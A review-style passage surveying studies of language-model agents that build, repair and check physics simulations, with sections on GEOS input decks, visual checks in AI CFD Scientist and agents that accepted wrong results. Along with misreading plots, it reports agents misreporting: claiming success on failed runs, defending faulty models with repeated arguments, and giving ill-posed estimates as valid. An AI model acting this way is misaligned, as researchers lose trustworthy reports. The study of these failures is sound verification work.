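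To catch contradictions that no coded check covers, the researchers also tried a language model as a critic. They prepared 12 pairs of decks, each with one valid deck and one that contradicted a single requirement the existing checks did not assess. The critic identified all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the 12 valid decks, sending the other 11 to a person. Of its 12 proposed corrections, 7 passed the input checks, and one of these also changed an unrelated setting. Taverniers and colleagues had decided beforehand that the critic must approve at least 11 valid decks, so they left it out of the main system. The critic may still be useful for listing possible problems. But if decks had to pass it before the next step, it would stop almost all of them, and engineers would probably soon begin to ignore it.

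### Repairing one entry instead of the whole deck

A GEOS deck contains a list of events that set when the program performs each action, including calling the solver. During development, a run produced warnings about events, and the language model rewrote the whole deck to eliminate the warnings. The new deck produced none, but it lacked the event that called the solver, so GEOS exited without taking a single time step.

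The system now makes local repairs where it can. If the researchers have written a fix for the error, code applies it. Otherwise, the model receives the request, the deck and the error messages, and proposes a change to one named attribute or element. It may delete an element only if nothing else in the deck refers to it. Code applies the change to a copy of the deck and checks the format, the physical limits and whether all required content is still there. If the copy fails a check, the original deck stays unchanged. The system does not try the same edit twice for the same error, and after a limited number of attempts it hands the problem to a person.

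These strict rules apply to decks the user supplies. When the model wrote the deck itself, it may return revised XML. The code rejects the revision if certain kinds of content, such as solvers or all of the wells, have disappeared. Changed values can pass this test, so the input and fidelity checks have to catch them.

To test local repair, Taverniers and colleagues broke two valid decks in three ways. They broke references to a well control and a solver in separate cases, and in the third they removed a table of rock properties whose values were in the request. GEOS stopped in all three cases. With repair on, the model fixed each fault with one edit, without seeing the correct version, and all three simulations were then accepted. After the solver reference was repaired, pressure, stress and displacement matched the original run in all 495 comparisons. The two valid decks passed unchanged.

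That result is clean but small. The researchers chose faults that matched repair methods they had already built. Every fault also stopped the program, so the test did not cover errors that let it keep running. All 20 accepted simulations in the main comparison succeeded on the first run, so repair contributed nothing to that result.

Removing the table of rock properties was a fair test of repair because the request contained the missing values. *IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) reports a repair where this is less clear. Its OpenFOAM agent fixed two planted faults without using its elaborate retrieval system, relying only on the program's messages, the files and a set of built-in notes. One fault was a mesh file that listed six corner points instead of eight. The other was a missing entry for the fluid's viscosity, which OpenFOAM's error message named.

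The message did not give the viscosity, however. The agent entered 0.000015 square metres per second, which is about right for air. OpenFOAM's standard tutorial for this flow, a square cavity with a moving lid, uses 0.01, which is about 670 times as much. Unless Kumar's version used a different value, the agent replaced an error that produced a message with one that did not. Kumar describes the repaired run as recovering the standard solution because the solver reached the end with shrinking residuals, but that can also happen with the wrong viscosity.

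### Rules for known problems

The deterministic code in the GEOS study works only where someone has written a rule, and the researchers developed those rules partly on the two problems in the main comparison. They acknowledge this and propose a test on problems, requests and defects they did not see during development. They also used only one language model to write the decks.

The most complex case is a single demonstration, in which the system modelled a layered site with three faults that could slip. From a plain-language request, it built the input deck and completed the simulation in 10.9 minutes without human help. The stored CO₂ matched the requested 60 million kilograms to within 0.4 kilograms. However, none of the 922 small surfaces that made up the faults slipped or opened, so the run did not test the behaviour that makes faults dangerous. To support such a site, the researchers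 had to write new rules for the friction, initial stresses and flow along the faults. This took a lot of expert work, but later users of the same kind of model can reuse the rules.

Deterministic code can also be wrong, and it repeats the same error every time. If the rule for the initial pressure and its check shared an error, all 20 simulations would have passed with that error. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the construction rules, the checks and their tests, under the lead author's direction and review. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents' tests can share the errors of the code under test, so this layer has the same risk, although human review should reduce it.

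The researchers reran an expert's deck for SPE11B, a public benchmark for CO₂ storage, used their code to calculate how much CO₂ was in different parts of the site, and compared the results with those published for GEOS. One of the seven quantities agreed to within 1.6%, but the other six were off by between 50% and 168% over the simulated 1,000 years. At the end, the amount of CO₂ in the seal was more than three times the published value. The language model was not involved in this test. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from the code that extracts the results or from the simulation itself. Either way, the physics and fidelity checks depend on amounts like these.

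The record of assumptions is also incomplete. When the synthesis code fills a gap with a default, it logs the value and the reason, but nobody has to approve the default. The log omits values that the language model made up, because the XML does not show where a value came from. AutoSAM's labels can miss such values too. Taverniers and colleagues list a traceable intermediate file as their first priority for future work.

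### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

In 2025, *CFDLLMBench* tested retrieval and repair separately in two agent systems that wrote OpenFOAM simulations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Each system could retrieve similar cases and had a reviewer agent that read the error messages and asked for another attempt. The table shows the percentage of simulations that ran and came close enough to the reference solution.

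| System and cases | With both | Without reviewer | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent, 110 variants of tutorials | 33.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, 110 variants of tutorials | 13.6 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Foam-Agent, 16 harder cases | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, 16 harder cases | 12.5 | 0 | 18.7 |

Removing the reviewer lowered the success rate every time, while removing retrieval lowered it for Foam-Agent but not for MetaOpenFOAM. The last two rows are weak evidence because there were only 16 harder cases, so a single case changes the success rate by about 6 percentage points.

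The reviewer looks less impressive when we also count how many simulations ran at all, which the benchmark recorded. On the tutorial variants, 92 of Foam-Agent's 110 simulations ran with both aids, and 37 were accurate. Without the reviewer, 41 ran and 22 were accurate. The reviewer therefore got 51 more simulations to run but made only 15 more accurate, so 36 more finished with a wrong answer. Retrieval had a similar effect, with 40 more simulations running and 10 more accurate, which suggests that both aids mainly removed errors that stop a simulation from running.

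The harder cases require the agent to build geometry that no tutorial contains, such as a channel with two square obstacles. A better model seems to help more here than better documents. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), MiniMax M2.1 consistently failed to build the geometry and mesh for four of these cases. GPT-5.2 succeeded, although a person gave it additional prompts to refine the meshes.

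In a side test with OpenFOAM, Taverniers and colleagues gave the model retrieved templates for a standard tutorial problem, a collapsing column of water, and all ten simulations passed the basic checks. Another problem, heat flowing between five regions, needs 56 consistent files. The model received a complete working case with the same layout, but it wrote only about 43 files, and none of five attempts ran. When code filled in the missing files from templates, all five ran. Better retrieval would not have helped, because the model already had the necessary information.

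Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) also studied GEOS in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model. They scored each deck from 0 to 1 by its similarity to an expert's, without running it. Their agent could always search the documentation by keyword. Adding a search by meaning lowered the score by 0.037 on average, but in earlier tests it had raised the score by 0.175 with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.115 with MiniMax M2.7. A capable agent that can already look through the files may gain little from a second way to search them.

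The same study shows again that structural errors are easier to fix than wrong values. With a format check and a short page of notes, the number of attempts that failed mainly because of a missing block fell from 6 to 3 out of 51, while the number that failed mainly because of a wrong value hardly changed, from 12 to 11. In one deck, the agent chose a stabilisation method that was wrong but that the format allows.

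Retrieval can improve the values in a script when the documentation contains them. Ho and colleagues also tested LAMMPS, which simulates moving atoms. The scripts were usually complete but had wrong units or parameters. Retrieval raised DeepSeek's score by about 1.6 points out of 10, and the notes raised it by about 2.1. Neither made much difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already got most values right. The test was small, with nine tasks and one run per setup, and a language model did the scoring. But the results fit those from GEOS, because a unit convention is the same for every user and can be looked up, while the initial pressure at a particular site has to be calculated.

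Retrieved examples also create a risk that agents will copy values that are wrong for the site being simulated, such as the permeability of rock at another site. Ho and colleagues removed up to half of the text from some requests and gave the agent a tool for asking a supervisor, another language model that had the full request, about the missing values. In 64 runs, the agents used the tool twice. They instead read example decks and copied values from similar problems. For one request, 15 of the 26 missing values appeared somewhere in the examples.

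An agent does not need to retrieve documentation that is short enough to fit in its prompt. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) put a selection of tutorials, examples and code for a quantum-simulation package directly into the prompt. The selection was about 43,000 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with about 800,000 for the package's full source code. Without the selection, the agents had to search the source code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.87 out of 10 on three tasks. The model often reported results and figures even though the simulation had failed. With the selection and a team of specialised agents, Gemini averaged 8.13 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 9.47.

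Li and colleagues report that the documentation alone improved results substantially. But the agents without it had no curated documentation to search, so the experiment does not show that reading such documentation in full works better than retrieving passages from it. Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. In an earlier version of their system, agents had a search tool for looking up notes but never used it. The notes helped only once they were permanently in the prompt. Even with full documentation, a minority of the failures in Li and colleagues' study looked plausible and needed an expert to notice them.

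Agents may also have to retrieve the simulator's output, because some reports are too long to return in full. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested this with PHREEQC, a water-chemistry program whose reports in the study reached almost 850,000 characters. When agents had to look up the report in a file instead of receiving it directly, they computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. An agent can therefore write a correct deck, run it successfully and still fail to report the correct value. Deterministic code that extracts the requested value would avoid this, if someone has specified which value to extract.

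## AI CFD Scientist: checking flow simulations by looking at the pictures

The checks on the GEOS simulations compare numbers, so each one covers only what someone thought to compare. Engineers also plot their results. A jet that bends sideways or fluid that passes through a wall is obvious in a picture, even if nobody has written a rule about it. Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *AI CFD Scientist*, give this inspection to a vision-language model. (CFD stands for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing liquids and gases.)

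AI CFD Scientist is one of the few systems that combine document retrieval, image analysis and a physical simulator. It searches the literature for ideas, runs OpenFOAM through Foam-Agent, and has a model check images of the flow before it accepts a result. It can also compile new physical models and draft a paper. Every part ran on GPT-5.5. The evidence is five demonstrations, which cost about $44 in model fees, and one small controlled test of the visual check.

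### From flow field to verdict

The check begins when a simulation has finished:

1. **Diagnostic plan.** An agent reads the request and the simulation's files and decides which quantities to plot. If the user has supplied reference data, it also plans a comparison.
2. **Plotting script.** Another agent writes a Python script that extracts these quantities and draws them.
3. **Readability test.** The vision-language model looks at the images and rejects any that it finds unreadable, which the system then redraws.
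4. **Physics judgement.** In a separate call, the model looks for the flow features that the request implies and judges whether the images are consistent with it.
5. **Verdict.** The model accepts the simulation, asks for a revision or orders a new run. For a new run, another agent rewrites the request and may borrow numerical settings from a similar simulation that worked. It must not change the quantity under study.

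The first two steps limit what the model can detect, because it receives only the images the script drew. Small differences are also hard to see. In one demonstration, the system simulated six fluids in the same channel, and the top speed ranged only from 1.45 to 1.52 metres per second. On a shared colour scale, the six images would look almost identical.

### A reattachment point in front of the step

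The best example of the check is the backward-facing step, a standard test case in which fluid flows over a sudden drop in the floor. The flow can't follow the corner, so it separates from the wall, swirls behind the step and reattaches to the floor further downstream. The distance from the step to the reattachment point, measured in step heights, depends strongly on the turbulence model, a set of simplified equations for the average effect of turbulence. A program can find this point from the friction on the floor, which changes sign there because fluid near the floor flows backwards inside the swirl and forwards after it.

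The system ran four turbulence models and was supposed to rank them. Its measuring program placed the reattachment point at −0.0332 step heights for one model and −0.0383 for each of the other three, which is upstream of the step. The visual check flagged the measurement as faulty but found the swirl plausible in the images from two of the models. The system withheld the ranking.

That was the right decision. Somasekharan and colleagues gave the same task to two general-purpose research agents, ARIS and DeepScientist, which also ran on GPT-5.5 and cost about as much. Both ranked the turbulence models without comparing them with an experiment. For one model, ARIS measured 7.76 step heights and DeepScientist measured 6.95. This gap is about as large as the spread between turbulence models within either agent's results, so neither ranking deserved much trust.

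However, a short script could have rejected the negative distance without any images, and could also have noticed that three different turbulence models agreed to four decimal places. The images did help with diagnosis, since they suggested that the measurement was wrong and not the flow. But the system didn't use this diagnosis to repair the measurement. The flow data was still on disk, so the system could have corrected the measuring program and obtained all four distances without another simulation. EasyFoam makes this kind of repair when only the extraction is at fault.

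### Errors that leave no trace in the picture

The same demonstration departed from the request in two ways that the published verdicts do not mention. The researchers had asked for a Reynolds-stress model, which represents turbulence in more detail than the other three models, but the system ran a second version of a simpler model already on the list. They had also asked for one mesh for all four simulations, but the meshes ranged from 26,960 to 38,068 cells. An image of the flow does not show which turbulence model produced it, so these errors call for a fidelity check.

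Another demonstration varied a jet's Reynolds number, which is the jet's speed times its width divided by the fluid's viscosity. The published width is 0.01 metres and the viscosity is 0.000015 square metres per second. With these values, a jet at 0.09 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 60, which matches its label in the results. But the jet labelled 600 has a top speed of 0.60 metres per second, which gives 400, and the jets labelled 150 and 200 come out at 160 and 220. If the published width and viscosity are right, the study never reached the top of the requested range. The system declined to report how the jet's oscillation depends on the Reynolds number because its program could not recover all the settings, but the labels remained in the results.

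In the same study, the check flagged one jet whose average centreline speed had dropped to 30% of the maximum, compared with 60 to 90% for the others. It reported sideways bending or unsteadiness as the suspected cause. The ratio alone is enough to flag the problem, but a picture helps by showing where the jet went.

In the most ambitious demonstration, AI CFD Scientist searched for a correction to a turbulence model for flow over a series of hills. A correction counted as progress only if it reduced the error in wall friction and the visual check accepted the flow. After 44 attempts, the error had fallen by 7.9%. The best correction adjusts the turbulence in four patches at fixed positions along the hill and has 16 coefficients, while the reference data has 99 points. It may fit this hill without improving the turbulence model in general, and the flow would look plausible either way. Somasekharan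 and colleagues call it a candidate and have not tested it on other shapes.

The visual check does not prevent errors in the written report either. A sample manuscript from the system justifies a related correction by stating that the standard turbulence model makes the swirl behind the hill too short. In the researchers' own results for that flow, the model makes the swirl too long, with the reattachment point at 7.75 hill heights, compared with 4.73 in the reference data.

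### Sixteen planted failures

Somasekharan and colleagues measured what the check catches using four simulations that it had accepted in normal use: the step, a jet, the hills and a channel. They made four damaged copies of each simulation, each with a different type of failure, and kept one undamaged copy as a control. The vision-language model then judged each copy once.

| Type of failure | What the researchers did | Flagged | What a short script could do |
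|---|---|---|---|
| Missing output | Deleted result folders | 4 of 4 | Check that the files exist |
| Wrong magnitude | Wrote an unattainable target into the request | 4 of 4 | Compare the result with the target |
| Broken data | Overwrote results with zeros | 4 of 4 | Look for zeros and NaN values |
| Unfinished run | Kept only the first 6 to 10% of the simulated time | 2 of 4 | Test whether the results have levelled off |
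| None (control) | Nothing | 4 of 4 | – |

(NaN means "not a number", which programs write after an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero.)

The check caught 14 of the 16 planted failures (87.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 97%). But it also flagged all four undamaged copies, so the only two simulations it accepted were faulty. One was a jet cut off after 6% of its simulated time, and the other was a channel flow cut off after 10%.

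Of the 18 simulations that the check flagged, 78% were faulty, compared with 80% of all 20. In this test, a flagged simulation was therefore no more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. Rejecting every simulation would have caught all 16 failures and raised the same four false alarms.

Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the test setup. The request for the controls mentioned items such as a frequency spectrum, but the test drew only a few of the usual figures, so the model correctly flagged the spectrum as missing. They expect this not to happen in normal use. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the main result. If the damaged copies came with similar requests, the model may have flagged some of them because figures were missing, not because it detected the damage. If their requests were different, the damage was not the only difference between them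 and the controls. Estimating how often the check rejects good simulations will require new controls.

The planted failures also do not test vision very well. A few lines of code can find deleted files, zeros and NaN values. Comparing a result with a target requires a person or a language model to read the target from the request, but it doesn't require an image. The unfinished runs are harder to catch. In the two that the check missed, the researchers had also changed the planned end time to match the last saved time, so a script comparing the two times would have missed them as well. Somasekharan and colleagues propose running deterministic code before the visual check to test whether the solution has stopped changing.

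None of the 16 failures resembles the ones that motivated the check, such as a wrong geometry or a missing flow feature. A better test would plant errors of that kind, such as a step at the wrong height or a wall that lets fluid slip along it, and leave all the files complete. It would also give the same model the numbers without the images, to show how much the images add.

The system's record in normal use may be more informative. Somasekharan and colleagues report that the check caught 7 of 21 silent failures in simulations that had already passed Foam-Agent's own review. This figure is hard to interpret because the four studies behind it together contained only 23 simulations. It may be that 21 is the number of simulations that passed the review, not the number of silent failures.

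In *CFD Forge* (2026), an OpenFOAM system, a language model sets up the simulation, proposes what to try next and writes the report, but only numerical checks for each type of flow can accept a result. In one comparison, a model that saw the evidence but not the results of these checks proposed accepting 12 of 13 detectable planted faults. This is the opposite of the error in Somasekharan and colleagues' test, where the model rejected nearly everything. Because models can err in either direction, a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. As with the GEOS rules, though, someone has to write the numerical checks for every type of flow.

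### How well models read scientific images

The visual check relies on a model's ability to tell from a scientific image whether the result is sound. Recent tests cast doubt on this ability, at least when the model looks at the image only once. None of the tests used flow fields or GPT-5.5, but two included a model closely related to GPT-5.5.

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar judgement. Quantum computers need frequent recalibration, and someone has to judge from a plot whether each measurement worked. The researchers gave 18 models 243 such cases, about three quarters of them simulated. The table shows three models' scores out of 100.

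| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plot | 88.5 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Classify the outcome | 57.2 | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Judge whether a fitted curve is reliable | 84.4 | 76.1 | 54.7 |
| Diagnose the calibration | 71.2 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Diagnose it after seeing labelled examples | 89.8 | 89.4 | 81.4 |

The models described the plots well but were much worse at judging them. GPT-5.4 gave the best descriptions, yet it often could not tell whether a curve matched the data points around it. In 85% of the models' wrong diagnoses, they reported that the calibration had worked when it had failed.

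Labelled examples helped the leading models a great deal. Before the diagnosis, each model saw one correctly labelled plot for every possible outcome. For flow simulations, an engineer could similarly supply images of a good step flow and several bad ones. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a new kind of failure would have no example. Some models also did worse with the examples. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, lost 18 points on the diagnoses.

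Scores are lower still on images from biology laboratories. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images such as gels, pictures of cells and maps of circular DNA. Experts in the relevant field consider these tasks routine. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each answered 26.5% of the questions correctly. Depending on the model, 83 to 93% of errors came from misreading the image, such as miscounting cells or picking the wrong label, rather than from the calculation or scientific reasoning that followed.

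Models did much better when they could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the image. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, although it used about 139 times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1%. For a simulation, the data that the plotting script used to make the image is still on disk, so code can read a speed or distance from it directly. This uses fewer tokens and is more accurate than measuring pixels.

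Lau and colleagues also prompted the models to state a confidence level. High-confidence answers were correct more often than the rest, but for every model, at most about 30% of these answers were correct. Over 96% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were marked high-confidence. A reviewer therefore can't rely on stated confidence to decide which images to look at.

### Unreadable labels and false premises

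An image may also lack the information that a question asks for. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred individual labels in bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers and asked eight models what the labels were. They chose labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart. In 71% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded that it could not tell. GPT-5.2 did so in 8% and made up an answer in 96%, so some of its answers apparently did both. The two models were almost equally good at describing clear charts.

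The readability test in AI CFD Scientist relies on the model to report when it cannot read something. Asking directly whether an image is readable may work better than asking about its contents. But GPT-5.2 mentioned blurred labels in only 23% of its open-ended descriptions, so an illegible colour scale could easily pass the test.

Oamen and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. Some referred to a line that wasn't in the chart, and others quoted a value 20 to 30% off. On a scale where 1 means the model always rejects the premise, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 for invented elements and 0.91 for wrong values. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and 0.75. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model, scored 0.04 on both. Most models, including Gemini, rejected wrong values more often than invented elements.

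A flow check can easily contain such a premise. If the request describes a swirl behind the step, the model knows what it should see before it looks. Asking it to describe the image first, without the request, would reduce this risk. The leading models' scores suggest they would usually notice a missing swirl anyway, but a check meant to catch rare failures needs to be more reliable than that.

### Where the information gets lost

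A model may misread a plot because it failed to detect the data points, or because it detected them but failed to use that information. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of three small open models to find out which, using simple scatter plots with up to 16 points. All three models counted a single point correctly every time, but none ever counted 16 correctly.

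The researchers recorded the numbers inside the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and inside the language model that receives those vectors. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict a point's coordinates from these numbers. The probes succeeded every time on the vision encoders but did less well on the language models, with a sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision and a small one in InternVL3. The positions were therefore present in the encoder, and much of the error seems to arise when the vectors pass to the language model.

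A probe can find information that the model never uses, and results from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters may not apply to GPT-5.5. But a second experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers gave LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text, both did much better at tasks such as calculating distances.

But with 16 to 128 points, a list of correct coordinates made all three models worse at finding overall patterns such as clusters, outliers and trends. If larger models behave similarly, images and numbers suit different parts of a flow check. For example, code can measure the reattachment length, and the model can look at the image to see whether there is a swirl.

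### A visual agent that only describes

*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. The system builds simulations of moving objects, such as colliding bodies or a car on a street, in the physics engine Chrono. It also combines all three tools, retrieving passages from the simulator's source code, manuals and user forum, running the simulation and examining a video of the result.

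A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes what the video shows, including the objects present, whether they overlap and how they move. It does not decide whether the simulation is acceptable. Wang and colleagues argue that a vision model "cannot observe forces and should not guess at them". Deterministic code checks the recorded positions for signs of trouble, such as NaN values, objects that jump between time steps or slowly sink, and contacts that never stop shaking.

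A separate review agent, running on Claude Opus 5, then compares the description, the scan and the plan the user approved. If the description mentions a frozen scene, for instance, the review agent checks the recorded positions before anyone changes the program, because the video may show something that moves very little. If there is a real fault, another agent makes one targeted repair and the system runs the simulation again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system stops and reports the cause.

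The design fits the results of Cao and colleagues, in which models were far better at describing plots than at judging them. It would also suit the backward-facing step case, where a description of the flow reattaching well downstream of the step would contradict the measured reattachment distance of −0.038. A review agent could then send only the measurement back for repair.

The published results do not show how much the division of labour helps, because Wang and colleagues did not test a version in which the visual agent makes the decision. They ran 80 short scenarios from a benchmark for video generators, and an external judge found 66 of them (82.5%) fully correct. The best video generator reached 52.5%, but it has no physics engine, so the comparison is little help in assessing the review. The judge was again Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss the same errors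 as the visual agent.

The review agent had accepted all 80 simulations before the external judge saw them, including the 14 that failed. Some failed because of how the video looked, such as snow that appeared as separate balls. In others, the program did not simulate what the prompt asked for. One was supposed to show a cork bobbing in water. The program used a rigid transparent block for the water and a formula for the buoyancy, so the cork moved but the water could not respond. A scan of the cork's position would find nothing wrong, and a description of the video might well mention a cork bobbing in water, but the code shows that the simulation contains no fluid.

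## Agents that accepted or defended wrong results

An agent that accepts a wrong result, as ChronoAgentic's review agent did 14 times, usually reports success and often argues that the result makes sense. How much a reviewer should trust such a report depends on how the error got through. The agent may not know the relevant physics or software (ignorance). It may know enough to find the problem but never test the result (failure to check). Or its report may contradict what it did or what its own data show (misreporting), which does not require intent to deceive.

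### Methane that seemed to react

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of graphene growth or the simulator MOOSE built a model of the process with help from language models. In this process, methane flows through a 60 cm tube furnace at low pressure and breaks down on hot copper foil, leaving a layer of carbon one atom thick. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) wrote the MOOSE input files, and the researcher ran them. The work involved no image analysis or automatic retrieval, but in some runs the prompts included rules that the researcher had taken from the literature. This is a case study with one user, so it can't give error rates.

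The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1,273 K, so it expands and speeds up about fourfold. In steady flow without a reaction, the correct equation for methane is

∇·(ρuY) = ∇·(ρD∇Y)

where ρ is the gas density, u the velocity, Y methane's share of the gas mass and D its diffusivity. The symbol ∇· stands for the net outflow from a point. Both models instead chose a ready-made MOOSE component that computes ∇·(uY), without the density. That is correct when the density is constant, but not in a gas that expands.

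If diffusion is ignored, the correct equation keeps Y constant along a straight tube, because no gas is lost and ρu stays constant. The wrong equation keeps uY constant, so when the gas speeds up by a factor of 4.2, Y falls to 24% of its inlet value even though nothing has consumed any methane.

In one version of this false loss, the simulated methane dipped by less than 1% around the copper foil, and in the other it fell to about 27% of the inlet value across the heated zone. In the main text, Chiang and He attribute the larger drop to a variant in which the flow term had effectively been removed. In the appendix, they attribute it to the wrong equation, which fits the calculation better. Both plots looked convincing because methane disappeared where the hot copper was, as it would in a working reaction. Chiang and He report no argument from the models in support of the result at this point.

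Switching off the surface reaction exposes the error. Methane should then be uniform, and any variation above 0.01% means the transport equation is wrong. The comparison has to cover the whole tube. The outlet is as cold as the inlet, so the gas slows down again on its way out, and much of the false loss could cancel before the end.

The study can't establish whether the models didn't know the correct equation or just used the available component. Claude initially left the density out of the diffusion term even when the prompt stated the correct form.

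### One argument for three faulty models

The second failure came after the transport equation was correct, when Claude added the growth of graphene on the copper. If θ is the share of the copper that graphene covers, then

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ

where J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles, J_etch the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ the amount of carbon in a full layer. Carbon settles only on bare copper, so J_dep must contain a factor of (1 − θ), which slows growth as the surface fills up.

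Claude's first version omitted that factor and the etching. The second had a boundary condition with no effect, inconsistent units and a fixed methane concentration instead of the simulated one. The third had an inverted density formula. Claude defended all three by arguing that the Damköhler number was far below 1.

The Damköhler number is the ratio of the speed of a reaction to the speed at which the gas flow supplies new material. A value far below 1 means that the reaction is slow and uses up very little of the gas. This can explain why the methane concentration hardly changed, but not why graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second in the third version.

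Growth should take roughly Γ/J_dep, which is 880 seconds with the values in Chiang and He's table. The simulated growth was therefore over 1,000 times too fast (they put the factor at about 200). The 98.5% coverage is also above the 95% at which the corrected model levels off.

When the researcher questioned the result, Claude gave a more detailed version of its argument, and when questioned again, it reframed the argument and reached the same conclusion. The solver had converged, the coverage was between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost exact, but these checks could not detect a wrong growth rate. Mathematical checks can catch many silent errors, and *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports a drop in such errors from 42% to 1.5%. In this case, the researcher found the errors by auditing the equations and code by hand. The paper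 on this case is inconsistent about which error mattered most. Its main text attributes the fast growth to the inverted density formula, but its appendix reports that such an inversion almost stopped the reaction.

GPT also used the Damköhler argument, but its model had the opposite problem. A faulty density formula had reduced the reaction to almost nothing, so as much methane left the tube as entered it. A test with an artificially thick copper foil revealed the fault. The agents had used the same argument to defend a reaction that was far too fast and one that barely happened, so it was no evidence that either model was right.

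Failure to check is a more likely cause of the missing (1 − θ) factor than ignorance, since the conversation had repeatedly covered self-limiting growth, which the factor describes. Claude had what it needed to calculate the expected growth time, but answered the researcher's questions with more reasoning instead. Chiang and He don't print those questions, so a more specific one, such as "How many seconds should this take?", might have led to a correction.

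The output in this case contained a sign of the error, but only someone who had worked out how long growth should take could recognize it. Park and colleagues argue, by contrast, that silent errors leave no sign in the output and can be found only by reading the simulation script.

In this project, a wrong input value also went unnoticed at first, without GPT defending it. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second, but the flow rate, pressure, inlet temperature and tube width give 3.45. The ratio of the two speeds equals the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature, so GPT probably used the furnace temperature by mistake. The check at that stage could not detect the error because it compared the speed in the middle of the tube with the speed at the inlet, and that ratio is the same however fast the gas enters. The researcher had chosen the check, so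 this was a human failure as well. Chiang and He count 13 further prompts before the error was found.

### Estimates that the data could not support

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, a system that writes and runs code for astrophysics. It can retrieve software documentation but did not analyze images in these tests. The first part was a controlled comparison on 14 tasks with CAMB, which calculates the expected patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Each setup made ten attempts per task. The score, from 0 to 1, was the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve, or 0 if there was no usable output.

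| Setup | Attempts with usable output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone, one attempt at the code | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

According to the paper's conclusion, all three setups ran on GPT-4o mini. It is an old model, and current ones would probably do much better without documentation.

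The agent without documentation (middle row) produced a wrong curve from largely correct parameters in about 47% of attempts, and these are the errors a reviewer is most likely to miss. GPT-4o mini alone mostly produced code that failed, which anyone would notice. The last two setups differed only in the documentation, so comparing them can identify errors caused by not knowing the software. Most of the errors disappeared once the agent could look up how to use CAMB.

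Even with the documentation, two tasks scored below 0.1. In one of them, most attempts left out an option that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the values were off by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation did not specify which units to use for that task.

In the second part, the agent attempted four research problems five times each. One problem was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the orbital speed of its gas. Different combinations of mass and concentration (how strongly the dark matter gathers at the centre) can fit such data almost equally well, so a careful analyst would warn that the data alone do not determine either value.

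The agent's mass estimates ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, while the published value is about 930 billion. Three of the five attempts also gave concentrations that Rawat and Flek consider unphysical. The agent reported its posteriors (the ranges of values that remain plausible after the fit) as valid results.

A hand calculation rules out the lowest estimate, 10 billion solar masses of dark matter. About 40 kiloparsecs from the centre, the galaxy's gas orbits at roughly 150 kilometres per second. The mass needed to hold it in orbit is v²r/G, where v is the speed, r the distance and G the gravitational constant, which comes to about 200 billion solar masses. Dark matter of the lowest estimate and the galaxy's stars and gas would together have far less mass than that.

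In another problem, the agent estimated the expansion rate of the universe from supernova distances. These data can't determine the rate unless the supernovae's true brightness is known independently. The agent's result only reflected the range it had allowed, 50 to 90 km/s/Mpc. The middle of that range, 70, is close to real measurements, so a reader could easily mistake such a result for a measurement. Rawat and Flek also fault the agent for treating the expansion rate as unknown, but their prompt had asked it to do that. The agent's mistake was failing to warn that the data couldn't determine the rate.

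Rawat and Flek conclude that the agent never volunteered known problems with its results. A partial exception was one attempt at NGC 3198, where it mentioned elongated contours in a plot, a sign of the ambiguity, but drew no conclusion about its estimates. The prompts did not ask for such problems. A reviewer therefore can't take an agent's silence as evidence that there is nothing to report, but could ask directly which values the data leave undetermined.

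This part of the study cannot show whether the agents lacked knowledge of the ambiguity or had that knowledge and failed to check for it. The researchers examined the outputs, which are the same in either case. Asking the model about the ambiguity separately, without the data analysis, would help distinguish the two.

### Finished files with wrong contents

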